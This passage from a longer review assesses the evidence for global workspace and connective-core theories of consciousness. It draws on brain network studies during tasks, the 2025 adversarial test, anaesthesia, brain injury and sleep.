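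This separates the availability of content from its influence, which Shanahan treats as one. VanRullen and Kanai count content as broadcast once a translation is available to each module. Shanahan requires broadcast to influence the processes themselves, and a translation in a copy that a module does not use has no influence on that module. By his standard, broadcast in the latent workspace reaches only the connected modules, so it is more selective than its name suggests.

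The 2020 paper contained no experiments. In *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), Léopold Maytié, Roland Bertin Johannet and VanRullen tested a learning agent that received images and a list of the scene's attributes. The agent trained partly by simulating the results of its actions within the workspace's shared code. It needed less experience of the real environment than the comparison systems and, unlike them, still performed well when one kind of input was missing. These results support the idea that a shared code is useful, but the experiments didn't test whether contents have to compete for it.

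### Telling the accounts apart

A system can have both a fixed bottleneck and flexible access, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. But the two accounts predict different effects of changing the content or interfering with the network.

| Test | Fixed hubs alone | Flexible routing without special hubs | Fixed hubs with changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the routes that two contents take | Same routes | Different routes | Same hubs, different partners |
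| Silence all the candidate hubs | Every broadcast fails | Only some broadcasts fail | Every broadcast fails |
| Stimulate one region during two different tasks | The effect spreads in the same way | The effect spreads in different ways | The effect passes through the same hubs but has different destinations |
| Shift a region's rhythm without changing how much it fires | Little effect on the route | The route changes, if coherence controls it | The hubs' partners change, if coherence controls them |

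The result of the first test could depend on the scale of measurement. In Connor and Shanahan's model, two patterns use entirely different loops of neurons within the same workspace. A brain scan of such a system would show one fixed hub, while recordings from single neurons would show a different set of active cells for each content. Studies of flexible hubs in people therefore have to distinguish a region that changes its partners from one that contains several separate routes.

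Silencing a region can also give misleading results. If the pulvinar adjusts the timing of other areas, silencing it could disrupt every broadcast even though no content passes through it. Researchers would need to record from the region as well, to see whether its activity varies with the content or only with which routes are open. Silencing one hub at a time could also lead researchers to overlook a hub that normally carries broadcasts, because other hubs may take over its traffic.

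In Shanahan's version, practised coalitions can use direct connections. This leads to a more specific prediction that silencing the core should disrupt a new combination of skills more than a familiar one. If researchers taught an animal two skills separately and then set a problem that required both, interfering with the core should impair the animal's first attempts most and have less effect as the combination became routine.

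## Brain recordings during perception and tasks

Fixed hubs should stay central when a person switches from reading to gambling, while flexible routes should change. Researchers can compare the two activities using brain recordings from awake people, but not using wiring maps.

### A functional rich club

In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) looked for brain regions with the same role in every task. They used fMRI recordings from 1,003 healthy people at rest and during seven tasks, which tested emotion, gambling, language, movement, relational reasoning, social judgement and working memory.

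They estimated the flow of information between regions with transfer entropy. From region X to region Y, this is the amount by which X's past improves a prediction of Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past provides. To make pairs comparable, they divided it by the information that both pasts provide together:

flow from X to Y = I(Y next; X past | Y past) / I(Y next; X past and Y past).

If Y's own past provides 0.6 bits about its next value and X's past adds 0.2, the flow from X to Y is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The flow from Y to X may differ, so the measure is directional, unlike a correlation.

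With the brain divided into 80 regions, sensory areas had the most outgoing flow, and areas that combine several kinds of information had the most incoming flow. Outgoing flow was similar in all the tasks, while incoming flow varied more.

Deco and colleagues define a functional rich club as a set of regions with strong flow among themselves, high incoming flow and low outgoing flow. They found one for each of the eight conditions (seven tasks and rest) and took the eight regions common to all of these clubs as the global workspace.

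| Conditions in which the region was a member | Regions |
|---|---|
| All eight | Left precuneus, left posterior cingulate cortex, left and right isthmus of the cingulate cortex, left putamen, left nucleus accumbens, right hippocampus, right amygdala |
| Seven | Right posterior cingulate cortex, right nucleus accumbens |
| Six | Left and right rostral anterior cingulate cortex |
| Five | Left amygdala, left globus pallidus internus |
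| Four | Left parahippocampal cortex |

The locations fit Shanahan's theory. All four cortical regions in the first row lie on the midline, and the anterior cingulate cortex appears with them in most conditions. Shanahan thought the 2008 wiring map should have included the basal ganglia (which include the putamen, nucleus accumbens and globus pallidus), the amygdala and the thalamus. The first two appear here, but the thalamus does not. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where Dehaene expected many workspace neurons, is also absent.

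The functional club and the structural rich club have mostly different members. Deco and colleagues calculated a structural club of ten regions, and only the left precuneus and the right isthmus belonged to both. Random sets of eight and ten regions out of 80 would share one on average, so an overlap of two is hardly more than expected by chance.

### Receiving and broadcasting

The definition of the functional rich club creates a problem for anyone looking for broadcast. After some algebra, the score that Deco and colleagues used to choose the members becomes

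score = flow within the set + flow into the set − flow out of the set.

Suppose two sets of regions each have an internal flow of 2 and an incoming flow of 5. The first has an outgoing flow of 1 and scores 6. The second has an outgoing flow of 5 and scores only 2, although it is the better candidate for broadcasting. Influence therefore plausibly converges on the functional rich club, but the method selects against regions that spread influence widely.

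Transfer entropy also doesn't prove influence. If a third region affects X after one second and Y after two, X's past will help predict Y even though X has no effect on Y. A region whose blood supply responds slowly may also seem to receive information from faster regions in every task, which could make a club look stable for reasons unrelated to thought.

The team partly addressed this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces and does not depend on blood flow. At rest, the MEG and fMRI estimates correlated at about 0.4 across cortical regions, for both incoming and outgoing flow, which offers limited reassurance. The fMRI analysis also kept only fluctuations with cycles of 12.5 to 125 seconds. If a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, as Baars and his colleagues estimate, the fMRI data cannot show one from start to finish.

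To test how much the club matters, Deco and colleagues built a whole-brain model with one oscillator per region and adjusted its connections to match the flow they had measured at rest. The best match had a correlation of 0.6. Removing the ten members of the resting club lowered the correlation by 0.28, while removing other regions lowered it by 0.16. The difference remained when they chose the others from the half of the brain's regions with the most incoming flow. Removing four club members was no worse than removing four other regions, but removing five was worse than removing five others.

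The simulated lesions add to a list of hubs by estimating what would happen without them. But the team had tuned the model to reproduce the same flow that defined the club, so the lesions show only that the club's members matter to that flow in the simulation. They don't establish whether a person without those members would lose the ability to combine information.

### Hubs that change partners

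In 2013, Michael Cole and colleagues looked for brain regions whose functional connectivity changes most between tasks. Participants carried out 64 tasks, each a different combination of a few simple rules. The largest changes involved the frontoparietal network, a group of regions that helps control behaviour and lies mostly on the outer surface of the frontal and parietal lobes. Its pattern of connectivity was distinctive enough to identify the task someone was doing. Cole and colleagues called its regions flexible hubs.

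The patterns were similar in practised and new tasks, which suggests that the brain reuses familiar patterns to follow an unfamiliar combination of rules. Such reuse is close to what Shanahan expects a medium of coupling to allow. The similarity gives less support to his idea that practised coalitions bypass the core, although the participants had much less practice at their tasks than a commuter has at crossing Victoria Station.

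*The diverse club* (2017), by Maxwell Bertolero, Thomas Yeo and Mark D'Esposito, also challenges the standard picture of which nodes are hubs. The team selected nodes by how evenly their links spread over the modules, which the participation index measures, rather than by their number of links. These nodes formed a "diverse club" that was more densely interlinked than the rich club, and its links mattered more for short paths across the network. They found diverse clubs in the brains of humans, macaques and worms, and in air traffic and a power grid. They also generated networks with a diverse club but no rich club.

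This definition is closer to Shanahan's than the rich club is, since he requires connector hubs. A brain could therefore have a connective core without an unusually dense rich club, and doubts about how rich clubs arise would matter less to his theory.

The eight regions that Deco and colleagues found in every condition are the best evidence here for fixed hubs. Cole and colleagues' results favour routing, because the frontoparietal regions' partners depend on the task. The diverse club fits both accounts, since its widespread links could be permanent main routes or a set of possible routes, only a few of which are used in each task.

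The first two findings also fit together. The flexible hubs are the same regions in all 64 tasks, which is better evidence for routing through particular hubs than for routing without hubs. Some members of the functional rich clubs also changed with the task. As in Connor and Shanahan's model, a single hub could still contain separate routes that fMRI would miss.

### Redundancy and synergy

Another weakness of correlation as a measure of integration is that two regions may be correlated because they hold the same information, which leaves nothing to combine. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, use a pair of eyes to explain the difference between redundant, synergistic and unique information. Either eye can provide the colour of an object, so this information is redundant. Stereoscopic depth requires both eyes, so it is synergistic.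 Each eye also sees a part of the periphery that the other can't, which gives it some unique information.

The exclusive-or rule is the simplest case of synergy. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a light comes on only if the results differ.

| First coin | Second coin | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Off |
| Heads | Tails | On |
| Tails | Heads | On |
| Tails | Tails | Off |

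Someone who sees only one coin still has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the light correctly, so each coin alone provides 0 bits about the light. The two together provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If the coins instead always matched and the light came on for heads, either coin would provide the whole bit, and all of it would be redundant.

For two sources, A and B, and a target, T, the general rule is

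I(A and B; T) = redundancy + unique information in A + unique information in B + synergy.

A and B each provide, alone, the redundant information plus their own unique information. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, define redundancy as the smaller of the information from A alone and the information from B alone. For the light, this gives 0 bits of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as it should.

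The rule can also give odd results. If the target is a written record of two independent coin flips, each coin provides a different bit, so one would expect 2 bits of unique information. The rule instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the record only lists the two results without combining them. Any figure for synergy in the brain therefore depends partly on how synergy is defined.

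Integrated information decomposition applies these ideas to a system that changes over time. Information in two parts can be redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second or synergistic. It can be any of these four now and any of them a moment later, which gives 16 combinations. For example, suppose somebody repeatedly resets two coins at random, except that a matching pair must stay matching and a mismatched pair must stay mismatched. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the next pair, but seeing both shows whether the next pair will match. The synergy persists because this bit of information is available only from both coins together, before and after the reset.

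The basic measure of integrated information, the whole minus its parts, is 1 for this system. It is also 1 if one coin's state merely passes to the other. The decomposition distinguishes combining information, as this system does, from only moving it, which is useful for a theory about forming coalitions.

### The synergistic core at rest

Luppi and colleagues measured persistent synergy and redundancy between every pair of 232 brain regions, using resting fMRI data from 100 people. They ranked the regions by the synergy and by the redundancy of their interactions, then subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. Redundancy dominated in sensory and motor regions, while synergy dominated in the frontoparietal network and the default mode network, which includes the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex. This synergistic core therefore includes the midline regions that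 Deco and colleagues emphasise and the flexible hubs of Cole and colleagues.

Redundant interactions formed a highly modular network and were stronger between regions with a direct pathway. Synergistic interactions formed a network with almost no modules and shorter effective paths, and they were stronger between different subnetworks and between regions with no direct pathway. This is roughly what one would expect if processes that usually work apart combine their information through intermediate regions. Luppi and colleagues suggest that the synergistic interactions could act as a global workspace.

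They also found that ordinary functional connectivity resembled redundancy more than synergy. A region that looks like a hub on a correlation map may therefore share information with many others without helping to combine it.

The comparison between humans and macaques offers a possible answer to the problem of the worm's rich club, because synergy may vary with ability. Synergy made up a larger share of total information flow in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundancy was the same. The difference was clear in the prefrontal cortex, where redundancy was more prominent in macaques and synergy in humans. Two species are too few to establish a trend, but comparing synergy across species is the right way to look for one.

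The synergistic core is weak evidence for broadcast, because sending the same content to ten regions would produce redundancy. Synergy measures how well two regions jointly predict their future, not how much they influence other regions. Each region's score is also relative, since it is the region's synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. A region 200 places from the bottom for synergy and 100 for redundancy gets the same score, 100, as one at 120 and 20.

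The participants were also at rest, so the results reveal little about what happens when someone solves a problem. Luppi and colleagues left the study of tasks to later work, and *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) still proposes measuring synergy during tasks of varying difficulty. Other researchers have studied how synergy changes when people lose consciousness. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy in language models.

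### Words seen and unseen

People are conscious both at rest and during tasks, so comparing these conditions can't isolate conscious perception. A better comparison uses the same stimulus with and without awareness. In *How the Brain Transitions from Conscious to Subliminal Perception*, Arese Lucini, Del Ferraro and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a 2001 fMRI experiment of this kind, in which Dehaene and colleagues flashed words for 30 milliseconds. The 15 participants reported seeing a word when blank screens came before and after it, but not when distracting patterns, called masks, replaced the blank screens.

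For each of 75 recordings with visible words, Arese Lucini and colleagues built a network from the voxels that the words activated, linking those with strongly correlated activity. They then removed the less connected voxels step by step, as Hagmann and colleagues had done with their wiring map, until only the innermost k-core remained. This core lay mostly in the left and right fusiform gyri, which help to recognise words, and in the left precentral gyrus, which contributes to movement. These were also the only areas that the masked words activated. Other areas that visible words activated, such as the supplementary motor area, appeared mainly in the outer layers of the network.

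Arese Lucini and colleagues conclude that the core of the functional network belongs to unconscious processing. This would be a serious problem for Shanahan if their core were a connective core, but it is a k-core, which needn't connect modules. If the activity of 51 neighbouring voxels is all correlated with one another, they form a 50-core even if none has a link to another region. Large areas that respond strongly to words can therefore produce a deep k-core by themselves, much as large modules produce misleading hubs.

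The comparison with unseen words is also indirect. The response to masked words was so weak that the team mapped it with a much looser statistical threshold, and they didn't build a network from it. Of the 340 voxels in that map, 112 belonged to the innermost core in every network that passed the team's overlap test.

The result can also be read in a way that fits workspace theory reasonably well. Masked and visible words both activate the specialist processes that recognise them, but only a visible word's influence then spreads. If so, the spread distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception, and the most densely correlated voxels are only where the spread starts.

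### The adversarial test of 2025

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding test of workspace theory so far. Supporters of the two theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before researchers committed to neither theory collected the data.

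The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and most appeared in three orientations. Participants had to spot two targets in each block, such as a particular face and a particular object, so the other categories were irrelevant to the task. This helped separate the brain activity involved in seeing a picture from the activity involved in responding to it. The team recorded 120 people with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with electrodes inside the skull, which doctors had implanted to locate the source of epileptic seizures.

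Supporters of integrated information theory expected the contents of consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. Workspace supporters made three predictions about the prefrontal cortex.

| Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity carries information about what a person sees | Partly confirmed: it distinguished faces from objects, but not individual identities, and gave at best weak evidence of orientation |
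| Ignition occurs when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Failed: responses occurred at the start but not, as predicted, at the end |
| Prefrontal and visual areas briefly synchronise about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears | Failed on the measure chosen in advance, but a later exploratory measure supported it |

To test the first prediction, Ferrante and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which kind of picture a person was seeing. Using recordings from implanted electrodes, it distinguished faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy in the prefrontal cortex and over 95 per cent at the back of the brain, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Using MEG recordings from the prefrontal cortex, it identified the orientation of faces with 35 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. That small difference may have come from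 signals that leaked in from areas further back.

The clearest failure was the missing response when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although 123 responded when a picture appeared. The same method found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so poor sensitivity is an unlikely explanation.

Integrated information theory didn't do better overall. Its supporters had predicted that synchrony within the back of the cortex would last as long as a person saw the picture, but the team did not find this. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) interprets the outcome as showing as much about the limits of the measurements as about the theories. It also reports that workspace supporters have published their own interpretation.

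### Consequences for a core on the midline

The failures count most directly against a workspace located mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues concentrated on that region because the two theories disagree most about it, and they accept that supporters could change the proposed location and keep the underlying mechanism. Shanahan's core runs along the midline. The team used MEG decoding to test the workspace predictions in regions that included the anterior and middle cingulate cortex, at the front and centre of that line, but not the precuneus or the posterior cingulate cortex, which have some of the strongest support from wiring maps and from Deco and colleagues' study.

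Placing the core elsewhere in the brain doesn't remove every difficulty. When a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience changes and they could report the change. On Shanahan's account, the new situation should influence the whole system through the core, so some part of the core ought to respond. In one MEG analysis, the anterior cingulate cortex responded at both the start and the end of a picture, but the result depended on the analysis settings and could again have come from leakage. A defender of the theory might reply that participants were already waiting for the next picture and that the blank screen never won the competition, but the experiment didn't measure this.

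The missing information about orientation and identity is less damaging if broadcast means influencing other regions rather than copying information to them, because a hub then need not contain a full picture of a face. But if the direction a face points changes what a person remembers or says, and that influence passes through a hub, the hub's activity must differ between left-facing and right-facing faces. Either fMRI, MEG and the implanted electrodes were too coarse to detect the difference, or this information reaches memory and speech by another route.

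Recordings from single neurons could help decide between these explanations. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test of the two theories in monkeys and mice. To test Shanahan's connective core as well, researchers would have to record from the back of the brain's midline and silence it while an animal perceives something.

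## Hub connectivity in anaesthesia, sleep and disorders of consciousness

A general anaesthetic can remove consciousness within minutes while leaving the brain's pathways intact. If consciousness depends on a connective core, communication through the core should fail under anaesthesia. Coalitions should also become less varied, and those that still form should mostly join directly linked regions, because other regions can only be coupled through the core.

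Shanahan's theory concerns awareness, but anaesthesia, coma and sleep also change arousal, or wakefulness. His commuter is awake as he crosses the station, but walks automatically, outside the conscious condition. According to *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs*, clinicians usually judge arousal by whether the eyes open and awareness by whether the patient responds. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs, such as following an object with their eyes.

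### Hubs that move after brain injury

In 2012, Sophie Achard and colleagues found that the brain networks of comatose patients resembled those of healthy people on global measures, but had their hubs in different places. *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* describes these hubs as "radically reorganized". Global measures such as average path length and clustering can therefore miss a relocation of hubs, the change that matters most to Shanahan.

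Researchers measure such changes with the hub disruption index, κ. For each region, they subtract its average degree in healthy people from its degree in the patient. Then they fit a straight line to the differences:

patient's degree − healthy degree = a + κ × healthy degree.

The slope, κ, is negative if hubs lose connections and less connected regions gain them. Suppose three regions have degrees of 10, 20 and 30 in healthy people, and all have a degree of 20 in a patient. The differences are +10, 0 and −10, so κ is −1, although the total degree is still 60.

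Oujamaa and colleagues (2023), in *Functional hub disruption emphasizes consciousness recovery in severe traumatic brain injury*, used this index to compare 34 patients with 20 healthy people, scanning the patients as they left intensive care and again at the end of rehabilitation. The first scans gave usable networks for 24 patients, and these networks were significantly disrupted. But 15 of the 24 patients were already conscious, so disrupted hubs do not by themselves indicate unconsciousness. Some connections were also unusually strong. Edlow and Massimini (2023) ask in their commentary on the study, *Are disorders of consciousness ‘dis’connection or ‘dys’connection syndromes?*, whether such patients have lost connections or have abnormal ones.

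*Disrupted multi-scale topological organization of directed functional brain networks* reports that the precuneus, the most consistent cortical member of the proposed cores, has fewer incoming and more outgoing functional links in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people. Deco and colleagues had found that in awake people, the left precuneus belonged to a group of regions with high incoming and low outgoing flow during every task. Influence from other regions therefore seems to converge less on the precuneus in these patients, but the patient study inferred direction from time delays, which can't establish that one region affects another.

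Sedation fits the prediction less well. *Reorganisation of Brain Hubs across Altered States of Consciousness* reports that as the dose of the anaesthetic propofol increased, hubs lost the most strength, while other regions tended to gain it. But the clearest losses were in visual, auditory and somatomotor (touch and movement) regions, and subcortical regions became more hub-like. Sensory regions may look like hubs only because their modules are large, so the index may have measured changes in regions that aren't really hubs. Chance can also make the index negative, because a region whose strength is overestimated in the first scan will tend to look weaker in the second. Repeat scans of people who stay awake would show how large this effect is.

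Hub location is not a reliable sign either. *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* cites an EEG study in which hubs were mostly towards the front of the brain under propofol, but also describes two brain-injured patients whose hubs became concentrated at the back.

### Activity that keeps to the wiring

In 2015, Pierre Barttfeld and colleagues tested the second part of the prediction by comparing patterns of brain activity in macaques awake and under propofol. Under the drug, activity varied less and followed the anatomical connections more closely.

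Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues replicated this result in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022). They divided fMRI recordings into short periods and calculated the functional connectivity in each. A clustering algorithm sorted these measurements into seven recurring patterns, or brain states, which they ranked by similarity to a map of the brain's wiring. In awake monkeys, all seven states were about equally common. Under propofol, the state most similar to the wiring dominated and the least similar vanished. The states most typical of waking had strong correlations among prefrontal, parietal and cingulate regions.

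Entropy can express the loss of variety, as in Shanahan's oscillator model. Seven equally common states have an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. If one state took up 70 per cent of the time and the other six shared the rest equally, the entropy would fall to 1.7 bits.

Human studies have found similar effects. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* reports that brain activity follows the anatomy more closely under propofol. *Dynamic local connectivity uncovers altered brain synchrony during propofol sedation* (Bharath, Panda and colleagues, 2017) measured connectivity in 36-second windows in 14 patients and found that it fluctuated less during sedation in several areas connected to the default mode network and around the cortex for touch and movement.

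Activity should follow the brain's wiring more closely if a connective core stops coupling regions that have no direct link. But weaker connections everywhere could have the same effect. If each link passes on 0.8 of a region's influence when a person is awake and 0.4 under anaesthesia, influence across one link halves, while influence across two links falls by three-quarters, from 0.64 to 0.16. Activity would then follow the wiring more closely even though the drug had affected every link equally and no hub had failed.

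Athena Demertzi and colleagues (2019) looked for changing patterns of brain activity in patients with disorders of consciousness and in anaesthetised volunteers. Conscious people had a complex pattern in which activity rose and fell together in some regions and moved in opposite directions in others. In *Dynamic Patterns of Global Brain Communication Differentiate Conscious From Unconscious Patients* (2021), Golkowski, Willnecker and colleagues also used brain-wide patterns that disappear under anaesthesia to distinguish patients after severe brain injury.

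*A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics* objects that such patterns may reflect responsiveness instead of consciousness. Demertzi and colleagues had compared patients who behaved alike at the bedside, some of whom could imagine playing tennis when asked to in the scanner. But imagining a game on request is demanding, so those patients probably also had better memory, language and attention. This is a serious problem for a theory of bare experience, but less so for Shanahan, for whom the conscious condition consists of being able to apply such abilities to a situation.

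### Feedback from frontal to parietal cortex

Workspace theory also predicts that anaesthetics interrupt communication between distant parts of the cortex. In awake people, frontal areas usually influence parietal areas (feedback) more than parietal areas influence frontal ones (feedforward). Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, recorded EEG from 18 surgical patients before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol or sevoflurane, and found that anaesthesia mainly reduced the feedback.

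Ketamine acts on different receptors, but *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* describes the same result: a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram reduced feedback and preserved feedforward influence. An effect common to all three drugs is more likely to matter for consciousness than one found with only one of them. EEG measures electrical activity directly, so changes in blood flow cannot explain the result.

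The result depends on the measure. *Electroencephalographic effects of ketamine on power, cross-frequency coupling, and connectivity* reports that frontal and parietal coherence stayed the same under ketamine, while the phase lag index fell. The phase lag index measures how consistently one signal runs ahead of another. It ignores signals that reach both electrodes at the same instant, which may come from a single source and can keep coherence high. Reviewers disagree about the evidence as a whole. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* calls the disconnection of the prefrontal cortex remarkably consistent, whereas *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review, says it surveys the literature because there is no clear evidence for a shared effect on frontoparietal connectivity.

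Under ketamine, too, people can lose contact with the world without losing experience. They stop responding to their surroundings, but *General Anesthesia* describes intense dreams and hallucinations. The brain's response to a magnetic pulse is almost as complex as in waking, unlike under propofol. If feedback fails while a person is having vivid experiences, it can't be necessary for all experience. It may instead support awareness of the environment. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms* links this awareness to frontoparietal regions on the outer side of the brain, and links dreams and other internally generated experience to regions on the midline.

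Measurements of glucose use fit this division. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that people who had lost contact with their surroundings under propofol, sevoflurane or dexmedetomidine had lower relative activity in the thalamus, posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus. Under S-ketamine, relative activity did not fall in the thalamus and rose in the right precuneus. A midline core could therefore stay active in someone who is dreaming but unresponsive. But glucose use only measures how active a region is, so it can't show whether that region couples others.

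### Gateways and broadcasters

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to connect these findings with Shanahan's core, in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*. They started from the synergistic core that some of the same researchers had mapped in awake people, and asked which of its regions gather information and which distribute it. In their scheme, gateways collect information from specialised modules, the workspace combines it, and broadcasters send the result back out. With several gateways and broadcasters, damage to one need not stop the process.

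The team remapped the synergistic core, this time dividing the brain into 454 regions, and treated the core as the workspace. For each region in the core, they calculated the participation index separately for its synergistic and redundant interactions. The modules were seven established networks of the resting brain, plus the subcortex.

A region was a gateway if it ranked higher for the spread of its synergistic interactions than for the spread of its redundant ones, because combining information from many modules should produce synergy. It was a broadcaster if it ranked higher for redundant spread, because sending the same information to many modules produces copies. For example, a region 90 places from the bottom for synergistic spread and 40 for redundant spread would score +50, making it a gateway. Broadcasters also had to belong to the workspace, so the method left out any region that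 ranked higher for redundancy than for synergy overall, even if it sent copies to the whole brain.

Most gateways were in the default mode network, and most broadcasters were in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where Dehaene and his colleagues expected them. Luppi and colleagues present this as support for Shanahan's connective core and as a way of assigning its functions to different regions.

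However, the ranking method would have found both kinds of region in almost any data. Both rankings cover the same regions, so the differences between them add up to zero, and any negative scores must be balanced by positive ones. The result is informative because the two groups match known networks. The measures also have no direction, so they don't show that information enters through gateways or leaves through broadcasters. Deco and colleagues provide some independent support for the claim that it enters through gateways, since the midline regions in their functional rich club received more than they sent.

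The researchers then looked for changes common to anaesthesia and brain injury. They had scans of 16 healthy volunteers (the results section gives 15) from when they were awake, deeply anaesthetised with propofol, and recovered. Under deep anaesthesia, the volunteers did not respond to speech, and only physical stimulation could rouse them. The patients were 22 people in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, an average of 13 months after their injury. The team had selected them from 71 recruits, excluding those with very extensive damage or too much head movement.

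Luppi and colleagues calculated the revised measure of integrated information, Φᴿ, for each of the 102,831 pairs of 454 brain regions. They counted a change only if it appeared in all three comparisons: between patients and awake volunteers, between anaesthesia and the earlier waking scan, and between anaesthesia and recovery. This excluded effects specific to propofol or to injury, as well as changes that did not reverse when the volunteers woke.

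The losses that passed this test were all between regions of the default mode network, including the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. Many were between the front and back of the brain. All of these regions were gateways. Integrated information increased in some regions, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, but none showed an increase in every version of the analysis. Luppi and colleagues suggest that unconsciousness results from a breakdown at the gateways to the workspace.

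This is the closest match to Shanahan's prediction so far. The affected regions lie largely where he placed the core, and the same losses occurred with two very different causes. But the result depends on using the revised measure of integrated information, which Luppi and colleagues have good mathematical reasons to prefer. The original measure showed no shared reductions, only increases.

The patient comparison also has weaknesses. Minimally conscious patients have some awareness by definition, so not all the patients were unconscious. The patients were scanned in Cambridge and the volunteers in Ontario, so differences between scanners might have contributed to the results. All the scans were taken at rest, which Luppi and colleagues accept may exaggerate the default mode network's role and understate the prefrontal cortex's.

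### Integrated information in four species

*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 15 people under sevoflurane and to macaques, marmosets and mice under various drugs. Average integrated information fell with every combination of species and drug except one light anaesthetic mixture in mice. It fell in that case too when the team used groups of six regions instead of pairs. In people, it rose again on recovery.

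This consistency makes it harder to attribute the results to one drug's effect on blood flow. The researchers also corrected the fMRI signal for the delay between neural activity and the blood's response. For a related measure, they tested whether head movement could explain the results. After they corrected for movement, some differences in people and marmosets were no longer significant, but others remained in every dataset.

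Control energy estimates the input needed to push the brain from one pattern of activity to the next through its existing wiring. It rose under anaesthesia in every case except with one drug in mice. This fits the idea that an anaesthetised brain has more difficulty switching between coalitions.

The locations of the losses fit a connective core less well. The largest reductions in integrated information were in visual and somatomotor cortex, although the midline regions of the default mode network were also affected. The 2024 study gives a possible explanation. In the propofol data alone, volunteers also lost integrated information in thalamic, auditory and somatomotor regions, but these regions no longer qualified when the researchers required the same change in patients. The sensory losses may reflect disconnection from the surroundings, and the midline losses may reflect an effect common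 to drugs and brain injury.

Luppi and colleagues also propose a cause unrelated to hubs. Of 81 genes, *PVALB*, which is active in a type of inhibitory neuron, had the distribution that best matched the losses. Regions where it was more active lost more integrated information; the correlation's magnitude was 0.40 across the human cortex and 0.61 across the macaque cortex. The team then increased inhibition in whole-brain models according to the map of this gene. Integrated information fell further than with equally smooth artificial maps, but only by about 3 per cent in the human model, 7 per cent in the macaque model and 2 per cent in the mouse model. The location of this inhibition therefore seems to matter, but it explains little of the loss in the models. The idea is still important because widespread inhibition could weaken hubs along with the rest of the brain.

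### Sleep and dreams

Sleep removes consciousness without a drug, but studies of brain networks during sleep have produced conflicting results. *Brain Map of Intrinsic Functional Flexibility in Anesthetized Monkeys and Awake Humans* describes some studies in which networks such as the default mode network persist after loss of consciousness, and others in which connectivity breaks down within and between networks under anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

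Such a breakdown can raise modularity or leave it unchanged. Suppose a brain has 100 strong functional links within its networks and 50 between them, so two-thirds of the links are within networks. If deep sleep removes 40 of the links between networks, the share within networks rises to 91 per cent and the brain becomes more modular. If sleep halves both kinds of link, the share stays at two-thirds, although the brain is much less integrated. Studies that keep a fixed number of the strongest links would miss this second change. A rise in modularity supports the connective core only if the weakened links between modules are the ones that run through hubs.

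Other recordings support a loss of integration more directly. The 2026 study cites work in which integrated information in the electrical activity of macaque brains fell during sleep and anaesthesia. It also cites an experiment in which inhibitory neurons carrying the *PVALB* marker affected how far a local stimulus spread through the cortex of sleeping and waking mice. This spread is close to what Shanahan means by broadcast.

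Dreams complicate all these comparisons, because a dreamer is unresponsive but has experiences. Luppi and colleagues note that people report dreams in up to 27 per cent of anaesthesia cases. In a group of 16 volunteers, that could be about four people. Averaging their data with the others' would hide the difference between unresponsiveness and unconsciousness, and might explain some of the increases in integrated information.

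Shanahan's theory predicts that the core carries more traffic during a dream than during dreamless sleep, even if the brain is cut off from the muscles and senses, because a dream can bring together images, memories and emotions. A good test is to wake people repeatedly from the same stage of sleep and compare brain activity before reports of dreams with activity before reports of no dream. This holds depth of sleep roughly constant, though it misses dreams that people forget.

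### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

Unlike the studies above, which compared states without changing activity at a chosen site, Tasserie and colleagues stimulated specific parts of the thalamus. They implanted electrodes in two macaques, kept them under a constant level of propofol, and stimulated either the central thalamus or a control site a few millimetres away in the ventrolateral thalamus. Luppi and colleagues later calculated integrated information using data from the same experiment.

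| Condition | Arousal score (out of 11) | Integrated information compared with propofol alone |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 11 | Higher |
| Propofol alone | 0 | – |
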